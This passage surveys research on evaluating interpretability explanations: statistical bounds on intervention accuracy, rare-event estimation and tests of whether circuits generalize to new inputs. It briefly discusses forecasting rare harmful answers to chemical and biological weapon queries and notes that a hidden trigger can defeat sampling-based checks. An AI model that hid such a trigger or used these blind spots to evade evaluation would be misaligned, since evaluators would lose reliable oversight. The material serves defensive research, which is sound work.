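Asiaee's method also lets evaluators look for failures without distorting the score. The sampler draws each intervention from the declared distribution with probability 1 − α, and otherwise from a second distribution that concentrates on suspected weak points. The method weights each result by the intervention's probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the mixture, so the weighted average still estimates the original F. For example, an intervention that the mixture draws five times as often as the declared distribution would counts for a fifth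 as much. Because the declared distribution always keeps its share of the mixture, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 1.43 at the α of 0.3 used in most of the experiments. Without this cap, one result with a very large weight could dominate the average.

A sampler that learned from earlier failures brought only a modest benefit in the experiments. To show that a poor abstraction had a fidelity below 0.70, plain random sampling needed a median of 88 tests over five matched runs and the learning sampler needed 118, although the learning sampler was faster in three of the five. To certify a good abstraction, plain sampling needed 1,217 tests and the learning sampler needed 3,800. These runs are weak evidence about rare failures, since the poor abstraction failed on nearly half of all swaps. The guarantee also assumes that base inputs are drawn at random from the declared distribution,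 so an evaluator can choose which interventions to test but not which base inputs.

Asiaee says that a certificate holds for one metric and one pair of distributions. It does not show that the metric captures the mechanism, or that the abstraction has the right causal structure. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong. Evaluators who scan many candidates and report the best must divide the error allowance among all the candidates. For 100 candidate circuits, this raises the zero-failure limit from 3/n to about 7.6/n.

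### When the average hides a failing slice

A narrow interval around an average doesn't show how the failures are distributed. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note whose author ran into the problem twice, describes how this misleads researchers. They intervene on a component, find that the average of some measure rises across the dataset, and conclude that the component does what the hypothesis claims. But if the intervention raises the measure by 1 on 1,000 prompts and has no effect on another 1,000, the average increase is 0.5, and the hypothesis seems to hold for the whole set when it is false for half of it.

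In one of the two cases, a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits a network's internal state into many separate features) seemed important for a name-completion task, and tests on the full set of prompts supported this. But the feature's activity showed that it was involved in only one of the two prompt types, the one in which the repeated name comes first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the other case, researchers added a direction to a model's internal state to push its answers one way. The average response rose smoothly as they pushed harder, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved the opposite way.

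The note recommends reporting the variance of an effect along with its average. This helps with graded measures, but for a pass-or-fail score such as IIA the variance depends only on the average. An IIA of 99% has the same variance whether the failures are scattered at random or fill one kind of prompt completely. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to split the tests by type, which leaves a smaller sample for each. If a type makes up 1% of 10,000 tests, it gets about 100, and even if all of them pass, a failure rate of up to 3% is still possible for that type. Researchers also have to know which types to look for. The note warns that trying one split after another until something turns up looks like p-hacking, which is searching the data until a result appears significant by chance. Another way to avoid relying on the average is to bound a high percentile of a circuit's error, which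 is discussed below with adversarial searches.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using an analysis that was standard at the time, they found brain regions that appeared to predict social emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

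It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate computed from a finite record of a network's activity. IIA fits this description because it is an average over a sample of interchange interventions, often for an alignment found by a partly random search, but researchers typically report it as a single number. Asiaee's intervals cover only the uncertainty in the score of a given alignment. Testing whether a second search, with other training inputs or another random seed, would find the same alignment requires rerunning the search.

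More data also fixes only one of the four problems that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes, the error that comes from a finite sample. It does not help if no explanation of the permitted kind fits the network, if researchers measure something other than what they claim, or if several incompatible explanations fit equally well. This last problem is the most serious of the four for inputs outside the test, because explanations that agree on everything tested can differ there by any amount. The adder's two swap directions, which both score 100% on small digits, are an example. When several explanations fit, the paper recommends that researchers report all of them, not just the one the search returned.

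It also recommends running the same analysis on deliberately randomized networks. If a trained network scores higher than all of 20 randomized ones, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. This comparison would have exposed the flexible alignments that Sutter and colleagues fitted to random networks. It guards against explanations that the method would produce for any network, but it doesn't widen the range of inputs tested. The framework assumes a fixed input distribution, and the inputs that users give a deployed model don't follow one.

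### Estimating events too rare to sample

Plain sampling needs about three billion tests without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a billion. Other methods need far fewer tests, but they rely on assumptions about the model or the inputs.

Wu and Hilton built a benchmark for such methods using three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words. The task was to estimate the probability that a model's top choice for the next token would be a given token. To find the true answers, they ran each model on 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to come up even once in plain sampling.

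Importance sampling, one of their two approaches, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then reweights each result by the ratio of the input's original probability to its new one. Asiaee applies the same correction to interventions. One version adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that make the rare output more likely. Both versions have to find inputs that produce the rare output.

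The other approach does not need such inputs. It records the model's final internal state on many random inputs and splits each state into its component along one chosen direction and the remainder. It then combines the component from one input with the remainder from another. The 65,000 states give 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the target token. The calculation assumes that the component and the remainder are independent, but the construction only guarantees that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

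Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that is zero for a perfect answer and punishes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. These are the averages for the four-layer model:

| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The same best-fitting constant for every token | 2.62 |
| Fitting a bell curve to the target token's margin | 2.48 |
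| Recombining internal states | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.48 |

An estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high would receive a loss of 1.48. That accuracy is useful for events whose probabilities span four orders of magnitude. But Wu and Hilton calculated the losses after fitting a correction to each method's outputs using the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real rare failure.

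Importance sampling was more accurate here, but it cannot work in some cases. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, yet anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. A model with a well-hidden trigger would be hard for importance sampling for the same reason. Recombining internal states avoids searching for such inputs, but its independence assumption was wrong, so its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling even with many more samples.

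Wu and Hilton also suggest a way to account for unfamiliar inputs. An evaluator could choose a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under it. This turns a question about shifted inputs into one about rare events, probably extremely rare ones. Their experiments used distributions much simpler than ordinary text, in which input tokens were independent of one another, and the behaviour was a single token.

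Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst cases in a small sample. A language model's answers to the same question vary, so a query that the model refuses almost every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts. The researchers call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability and study how the highest such probability grows with the number of queries.

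The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line through the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts such a line for a broad class of distributions. If the line holds, −ln p for the top query shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top query in 1,000 has one in 10,000, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Falling by a third at each further step, it would reach 6.1 for the top query in 10,000, a probability of about 1 in 460, and 4.1 for the top query in 100,000, about 1 in 60.

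Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

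The forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the adversaries do not adapt. They also assume that the worst case in a large sample is a more extreme version of the worst cases in a small one. That is reasonable for a model that refuses with varying firmness. But if a model misbehaves only when a query contains a particular phrase, the ten highest scores from queries without the phrase would give no sign of the failure.

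*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) revisits Wu and Hilton's benchmark and finds that the importance-sampling methods often estimate exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because they never find an input that produces them. The correction fitted to the true probabilities hid these zeros by replacing them with a positive constant. Recombining internal states never gave estimates of zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

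Their own method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. The method starts with a population of internal states and measures how close each one comes to producing the target token. It discards those below a threshold, copies the survivors, moves the copies at random, and raises the threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round. The random moves follow a distribution fitted to the model's typical internal states, with heavier tails than a bell curve.

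Multilevel splitting's estimates were closer to the truth on average than recombination's, but they varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a probability than to overestimate it. When the two errors were about equally bad, multilevel splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the methods nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were much worse, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are also uncertain, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

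Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. The fitted distribution may be wrong in the tails, which they say caused some severe underestimates, and the internal states that the method reaches may not correspond to any real text. They tested only models with up to four layers. They also describe a 2026 method by Rico Angell and colleagues that handles full responses to a fixed prompt. It samples from a version of the model steered towards unsafe answers, then reweights the results. Also in 2026, Wilson Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of rare events in random networks without sampling, an approach closer to the heuristic arguments discussed below alongside proofs.

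These methods estimate how often a model produces an output. Wu and Hilton's definition covers any yes-or-no property of that output, so someone could apply it to a causal abstraction by treating the network, the swap and the high-level model as one program that outputs "agree" or "disagree", then estimating the probability of "disagree". To extrapolate as Jones and colleagues do, they would need a graded score, such as the probability that the network assigns to the predicted answer after a swap. Even a graded score would fail on the adder. Every swap of unit A on small digits produces exactly the predicted sum, so no score moves closer to failure as the digits approach 4.

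## Experiments that try known mechanisms on new kinds of input

Some researchers take a mechanism that has already passed its tests on one kind of input, switch to another kind, and check whether the same description still predicts what the network does. Geiger and colleagues imagined a version of this experiment in which a child who compares shapes and faces correctly is then shown arrows.

### A price comparison in new wording

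The most encouraging result comes from Wu and colleagues' study of Alpaca, a language model asked to judge whether a price lies between two bounds. Two high-level models passed the main test. One has a single yes-or-no variable for whether the price is above the lower bound, and the other adds a variable for whether it is below the upper bound. The study's method, Boundless DAS, extends distributed alignment search (DAS) by learning how many dimensions of the internal state carry each variable, along with the rotation. In ordinary DAS, the researcher chooses that number. Alpaca's internal state has 4,096 dimensions at each token, and a successfully aligned variable took up 5 to 10% of them.

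To test whether an alignment would transfer, Wu and colleagues refitted it on a single instruction, with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars. On those prompts, "above the lower bound" and "above 5.49" are always both true or both false. The researchers then froze the alignment and moved the bounds to 2.51 and 5.51, so that a price of 4 dollars is above the lower bound but below 5.49. IIA was 0.94 with the old bounds and 0.95 with the new ones, equal to Alpaca's accuracy on the task in both cases. An alignment that had only picked up "above 5.49" should have done worse on prices between 2.51 and 5.49.

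Wu and colleagues also changed the wording of the prompts. In one test, they put irrelevant text before the instruction, using 20 prefixes written by GPT-4, which also moved the task to later positions in the prompt. In another, they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". They also ran the alignment separately on prompts that Alpaca gets right and on 1,000 that it gets wrong.

| Test | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation with main test |
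|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, lower bound only | 0.85 | 0.90 | – |
| Main test, both bounds | 0.85 | 0.86 | – |
| Bounds 5.49 and 8.49 (alignment fitted here) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Bounds 2.51 and 5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant text first | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" or "False" as answers | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Only prompts Alpaca gets right | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Only prompts Alpaca gets wrong | 0 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

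The IIA column gives the best score at any layer and position, so high values in different rows could come from different places in the network. To check this, the last column gives the correlation between each row's scores across all layers and positions and those in the main test. The patterns mostly agree. The correlation is lower with "True" and "False", but it rises to 0.92 if we leave out the top three layers at the last position, where IIA drops. Alpaca apparently combines the comparison with the wording of the answer only at the end, so the variable carried over to the new instruction but the last step of the computation did not.

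The score of 0.71 on wrongly answered prompts is harder to interpret. The alignment clearly fits these prompts less well, and interchange tests usually filter them out. Wu and colleagues nevertheless take the score, together with the correlation of 0.84, as a sign that the same mechanism is at work and narrowly misses the right answer.

The best reason to trust the positive results is a control experiment in which Wu and colleagues fitted an alignment to a network with the same architecture but random weights, which cannot do the task. The best alignment reached an IIA of 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%), and its IIA fell to 0% on all the robustness tests. Changing the input therefore distinguished an alignment that fitted by chance from one that did not fit by chance, much as new names did in Sutter and colleagues' experiments.

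Alpaca was still at least 84% accurate under every change to the bounds or the wording, so these tests do not show what happens to the mechanism when the behaviour breaks down. The tests also used the main test's limits on the prices and on the gap between the bounds.

### A name-completion circuit on prompts with two repeated names

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that the proposed algorithm should get wrong, whereas the algorithm proposed for Alpaca could handle its new prompts.

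They returned to GPT-2 small and the circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The published explanation has two parts, the circuit itself and the algorithm that it supposedly implements:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

In the circuit, some heads detect a repeated name. Inhibition heads use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the name that still gets attention into the output.

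The first variant repeats both names. It inserts "Mary was happy" after the trip to the store and gives John's drink a sentence of its own. Step 2 then removes both names, so none is left. The second variant adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears three times. If the algorithm suppresses the most frequent name, it should answer "John". GPT-2 small nevertheless prefers "Mary" on both variants.

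Nainani and colleagues ran 200 prompts of each kind and measured the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. A difference of 2.12, for example, means odds of about 8 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, or 89% to 11%.

| Prompt | Full GPT-2 small | Original circuit alone | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
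| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model becomes less confident as Mary's name is repeated, but the original circuit stays almost as confident as before. With three mentions of Mary, the circuit's score is 2.59 times the full model's. This is a failure even though the circuit gives the right answer, because a circuit is supposed to reproduce what the network does.

The cause is mean ablation, the method researchers use to isolate a circuit, which replaces the signal on every connection outside the circuit with its average over many prompts. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a connection to the heads that detect repeats, because no other word's connection mattered on the original prompts. On the new prompts, mean ablation therefore cuts the second "Mary" off from those heads. They receive a signal about only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer,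 and the rest of the circuit suppresses that name, so the evaluation in effect gives the circuit the answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject.

They traced the effect through particular heads. In the full model, one inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, the same head gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary". Two other inhibition heads attend much more to "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small still usually answers correctly.

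Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search on the new prompts to find out how the full model handles them. They found all 26 components of the old circuit, in the same roles, and no new name-mover heads. The circuit for two mentions of Mary adds 10 connections to the original 110, and the circuit for three mentions adds 20. All the new connections carry the extra mentions of "Mary" to the heads that handle repeats. Adding them lowers the circuit's score, which brings it closer to the full model's, but the new circuits recover only a little over three quarters of the model's preference for the right name.

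The original set of heads carried over intact and needed only a few more input connections, so the list of components was a good description of a wider range of behaviour than anyone had tested. The algorithm did not carry over, because removing every repeated name cannot yield "Mary" when Mary is also repeated. The new circuit does not come with a full replacement rule. Both the model and the circuit do better when Mary's name comes first in the prompt, and one early head mostly attends to whichever name appeared first. Nainani and colleagues think this head determines which repeated name the network suppresses, but they leave a detailed study to later work.

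Comparing the isolated circuit with the full model on the new prompts showed that the explanation did not generalize. Running the circuit alone would have suggested that it did, because the circuit's answers were nearly perfect. The comparison averaged over 200 prompts, so it does not show the circuit's worst errors on single prompts, which are discussed below with adversarial searches.

### Binding entities in longer lists

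To answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model has to connect "pie" with "Ann", which researchers call entity binding. Interchange experiments with two or three such pairs supported the view that the model finds the position of the clause containing "pie", here the second, and fetches the name from that position. Studies with seven pairs also found this positional mechanism, but it predicted the models' behaviour much less well.

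Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 clauses and proposed two further mechanisms. All three would give the same answer on any ordinary prompt, so the researchers needed swaps on which they disagree. One of their examples uses this base input:

Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?

The source input shuffles the pairs and asks about someone else:

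Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They take the internal state at the last token of the source, just before the model retrieves an answer, and put it into the run on the base. The answer depends on what that state contains:

| Mechanism | What the source state contains | Answer on the base |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second clause" | jam |
| Lexical | "the clause with Ann" | ale |
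| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | – | tea |

The lexical mechanism looks up the word in the question and returns whatever the text pairs with it. It works for "What does Tim love?", because "tea" comes after "Tim" and the internal state at "tea" can include information about Tim. These models only pass information forwards through the text, so the state at "Tim" contains nothing about tea, and the lexical mechanism cannot answer "Who loves tea?". The reflexive mechanism can, because the model copies a pointer to "Tim" into the state at "tea" while reading. When the question mentions tea, the model follows that pointer back to "Tim".

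The swap would produce "pie" in the table whether the swapped state held the answer itself or a pointer to it. To distinguish the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that its answer was "cod", a word that does not occur in the base. The model did not output "cod", which it would have done if the state held the answer. When they made the swap one layer later, after the model had followed the pointer, it did output "cod". So the network was not suppressing absent words, and the earlier swap carried a pointer that had no target in the base.

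With 20 clauses, swaps at the first and last positions behaved almost exactly as the positional account predicts, but in the middle of the list it matched only about 20% of the model's answers. The other two mechanisms accounted for much of the rest. The reflexive mechanism contributed more when the answer came first in its clause, the lexical mechanism contributed more when it came last, and both contributed when it came in between. Answers that no mechanism predicted exactly tended to fall near the position the positional account predicted, so the positional signal was still present but less precise.

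Longer lists also make the text longer, so length alone might have caused the blurring. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with neutral sentences until they matched the length of a 20-clause list. The results barely changed, which suggests that the blurring comes from the number of things the model has to bind. In lists of 3 to 20 clauses, the positional mechanism got steadily weaker in the middle and stayed effective at the ends. The earlier tests could hardly have detected this, because they used lists of two or three pairs, which have at most one middle pair.

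The researchers then combined the mechanisms into one high-level model. For each clause i in the list, it computes a score:

score of i = w × (height at i of a bell curve centred on the clause that the positional mechanism picks)
+ a (only if the lexical mechanism picks i)
+ b (only if the reflexive mechanism picks i)

The scores then become probabilities. The width of the bell curve depends on the position, and the fitted curves turned out narrow at the start, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end. The weights a and b also vary with position. The data came from 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of positions that the three mechanisms could pick, or 1.2 million swaps in all. The researchers fitted the model on 70% of the combinations and tested it on 15%. This table gives the average similarity between predicted and actual probabilities (1 is a perfect match) for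 a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model:

| High-level model | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with the positional signal on a single clause | 0.85 |
| Positional only, with a bell curve | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Every clause equally likely | 0.50 |
| Positional only, on a single clause | 0.44 |

The older account, in the last row, does worse than a uniform guess over the clauses because it puts all its probability on one clause and is often wrong. This explains some of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95. Letting the positional signal spread to neighbouring clauses raises the older account's score to 0.76 without any other mechanism, so the fairest measure of what the new mechanisms add is the increase from 0.76 to 0.95. On another task and on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full combination scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

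The score of 0.95 comes from lists with the same length and template as the fitting data. The weights a and b also have a separate value for each of 20 positions, so the fitted model does not apply to a list of 30 without refitting. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the mechanisms themselves much more widely. They found the same pattern in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, in all ten binding tasks on the two models tested on those tasks, and with a dozen different phrasings of the clauses.

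Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler text between the clauses, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. The pattern held even when the text was ten times as long as the original. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal blurred further. At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. The researchers suggest this might explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts. A high-level model with fixed weights would make wrong predictions on these prompts even though it includes the right mechanisms.

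### Simplified models outside their training data

Researchers also commonly simplify a model's internal states, for example by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most, and then interpret what remains. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

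They trained two-layer language models on sequences of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 kinds of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The models had to predict closing brackets at least 10 places after the matching opening ones. The models were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention mechanism, using 1,000 training sequences to choose which directions to keep. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still nearly all correct, so a researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

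A simplification can also be more accurate than the network it is meant to explain. Friedman and colleagues tried another simplification, which uses no data and puts all of the layer's attention on the highest-scoring bracket. It matched the original network except on deep nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplification can therefore pass one test on new inputs and fail another.

The gap also appeared in somewhat larger models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The difference was greatest where prediction requires a precise rule, such as copying a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head that seems to do such copying cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. There was no visible gap on more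 deeply nested Java, perhaps because other clues in real code usually show which bracket comes next.

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The data used to choose the directions may lack examples of features that matter on other inputs, in which case adding such examples should help. Or a feature may be present but weak. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the second case in a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping the two strongest directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but keeping fewer than four left accuracy on the hard feature at chance. If a network uses weakly represented features mainly on unusual inputs, a method that keeps only the strongest features will look accurate on ordinary inputs and fail on unusual ones.

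The networks were small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps.

### Circuits that change from one subtask to the next

Friedman and colleagues test a fixed explanation on new inputs, whereas Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, searches for a circuit separately on each kind of input and measures how much it changes. The method splits a task into subtasks and, for each one, scores every connection in the network by how much the model's performance changes when that connection is ablated. It then ranks the connections by score and computes the correlation between the rankings for two subtasks. A model is stable on a task if the average correlation between the task's subtasks is high.

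Sun applied this to addition in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each number could have one to eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks. Sun linked subtasks whose correlation was at least 0.6, and they fell into roughly five groups, including problems with numbers of equal length, those with the longer number first and those with the longer number second. Since a + b equals b + a, a model that adds properly should treat the last two alike. But Gemma's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between some pairs of subtasks that differ only in the order of the numbers. Accuracy declined smoothly within a group as the numbers got longer, but it could drop sharply between groups.

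Whether a change of circuit is a bad sign depends on the task. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on true-or-false expressions. If the only operator is "not", extra parentheses do not change the answer. The model still used significantly different circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its performance by 40%. When expressions also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. The circuits differed here too, as they should, and performance held up. So a stability score does not predict generalization unless researchers already know which inputs should share a mechanism.

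The measure is also indirect. The rank correlation counts all of Gemma's roughly 79,000 connections equally, so changes in the order of unimportant ones can lower it. Sun partly checked this by comparing the 200 most important components and found that they overlapped heavily within a group. The number of groups also depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one group, which suggests that some components matter for every kind of addition. Sun also acknowledges that two different circuits could carry out the same algorithm. The evidence supports a link between changing circuits and uneven performance but doesn't show that one causes the other.

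### Persisted, replaced or wrong from the start

When an explanation fails on new inputs on which the network still does the task, there are two possible reasons. The network may have switched to another mechanism, or the explanation may have been wrong all along in a way that the old inputs could not reveal. To tell them apart, researchers can look for an explanation on the new inputs and then try it on the old ones:

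| Old explanation on new inputs | New explanation on old inputs | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| passes | – | the mechanism persists |
| fails | fails | another mechanism replaces it |
| fails | passes | the old description was wrong from the start |

The three-digit adder belongs in the last row, since the swap direction that fits all digits also works on the small ones.

Alpaca's comparison with the lower bound persisted under every prompt change that Wu and colleagues tried. The components of the name-completion circuit also persisted, but the algorithm attributed to it was wrong from the start. The connections that carry a second "Mary" to the repeat-detecting heads make no difference when Mary appears only once, so the larger circuit covers the original prompts too. The low-dimensional bracket models have the same problem, since the original network works on both familiar and unfamiliar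 structures and the simplification discarded something it uses.

In entity binding, the positional mechanism controls the answer at the ends of a list and has much less influence in the middle. A single high-level model with three signals covers both cases, which suggests that the purely positional account was incomplete even where it predicted well, rather than that another mechanism replaces the positional one in the middle. The different groups in Sun's addition experiments may be a clearer case of replacement. Showing this would require running the circuit from one group on the problems of another.

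An explanation that lists the old rule for old inputs and the new rule for new ones will pass on both sets, so passing both in the table is little evidence for a new explanation unless it is simpler than such a list. Even the combined binding model is partly a list, since it has separate weights for each of 20 positions.

If another mechanism takes over on new inputs, the old explanation is still true on its stated domain, and the task is to find where it stops holding. But if the explanation was wrong from the start, someone who relies on it to edit or monitor the network may be targeting the wrong part even inside that domain.

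How often each outcome occurs in large models is still unclear. Only Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested models with more than 10 billion parameters, and none of these studies used a frontier model of 2026. Size can change the result, since the positional mechanism was stronger in larger Qwen models. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list poor performance under distribution shift as a limitation of the field, but this is a general judgement, not a measured rate.

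Researchers chose most of the new inputs in these experiments by guessing where an explanation might break. Nainani and colleagues could write a prompt with two repeated names because the published algorithm had explicit rules about repeated names. When an explanation has not been written out as rules, researchers have no such guide to which prompts to try.

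## Methods that find which inputs an explanation covers

An average IIA doesn't show which inputs an explanation fails on, but the pattern of passes and failures behind it can. Several methods use that pattern to work out which inputs an explanation holds on, so researchers have to guess less than they did in the experiments above.

### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

In their original case study, Geiger and colleagues looked for the passing subset by drawing a graph of the examples. They linked two examples if the swaps between them succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. One failed swap is enough to keep an input out of the group, so a few chance failures can break up a group that the explanation otherwise fits well.

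In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li and colleagues relax the requirement and add a way to classify inputs that were not in the graph. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment by any standard method, such as DAS. If its IIA is close to 100%, the explanation may already be adequate, and if it is close to chance, the alignment is probably useless. The remaining steps are for scores in between.
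3. Swap between all pairs of inputs, build the graph, and search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links are present. This share is called the density. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, keeps adding whichever input leaves the density highest, and stops when any addition would take it below 98%. The largest group becomes a "bucket", and the search can then continue on the inputs that are left.
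4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket an unseen input belongs to, using either hand-labelled properties of the input or sparse-autoencoder features of the network's internal state.

On the three-digit adder, with S aligned to unit A and all ten digits allowed, a swap succeeds exactly when the two inputs have the same overflow. The 550 inputs with x + y of 9 or less are therefore all linked, and the search would find them as the first bucket. It would also include five inputs that overflow, because their failed swaps with the other 550 lower the density only to 98.2%. A bucket can therefore contain a few inputs on which the explanation nearly always fails. If the sample has only digits from 0 to 4, every pair is linked and the method finds no boundary, because none of the sampled inputs overflow.

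The first experiment used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate the formula "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each variable represents whether two particular input symbols are equal or different. Li and colleagues deliberately began with a poor high-level model whose only variable was the final answer. At one place in the network, DAS found an alignment for this variable with an IIA of about 0.78. In the bucket of inputs that fitted well, "o1 and o2" was almost always false, so the answer was the value of o3.

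This suggests that the aligned direction carries only o3, which would produce about the observed score. Swapping o3 alone gives the wrong answer only if the source's o3 is false and the two inputs differ on "o1 and o2". Each of the three variables is true half the time, so this happens in 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75% of pairs, for an IIA of about 81%. Li and colleagues then added "o1 and o2" to the high-level model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated o1 from o2 and recovered the full formula.

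The second experiment returned to entity binding, with lists of ten clauses such as "John fills a cup with beer" and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Li and colleagues tested the purely positional account on 512 correctly answered prompts, which takes about 260,000 swaps. Only 24% of the possible links were present. The bucket contained mostly questions about the first three clauses and the last one, and the middle clauses fell outside it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found the same weakness by comparing scores at each position. Li and colleagues found it from the graph, without choosing position as the property to examine.

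High IIA inside a bucket is expected, because the search chose those inputs for their successful swaps. The classifiers provide better evidence, since they must identify good inputs that were not in the search. A classifier that used only the position of the clause in question selected inputs with an IIA of 90% and a density of 81%. One that used sparse-autoencoder features reached 98% and 97%. Position therefore largely predicts where the explanation works, but the network's internal state contains further information.

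The third experiment tested factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B with prompts such as "People in Paris speak". It used a variant of DAS to search the model's internal state for a subspace that carries a city's language but not its country, continent or time zone. The subspace reached an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data, and the graph's density was about 10%. But two buckets, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each had an IIA of about 98%. Another classifier based on sparse-autoencoder features reproduced the division with 90% accuracy.

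These two buckets are weak evidence that the subspace encodes language. If the base and the source are both English-speaking cities, the high-level model predicts that the swap will leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no influence on the answer would also pass. Similarly, in the logic task the answer is always "true" when "o1 and o2" is true, so swaps between such inputs succeed whatever the direction encodes. A bucket supports an explanation only if it includes many pairs for which the predicted answer changes.

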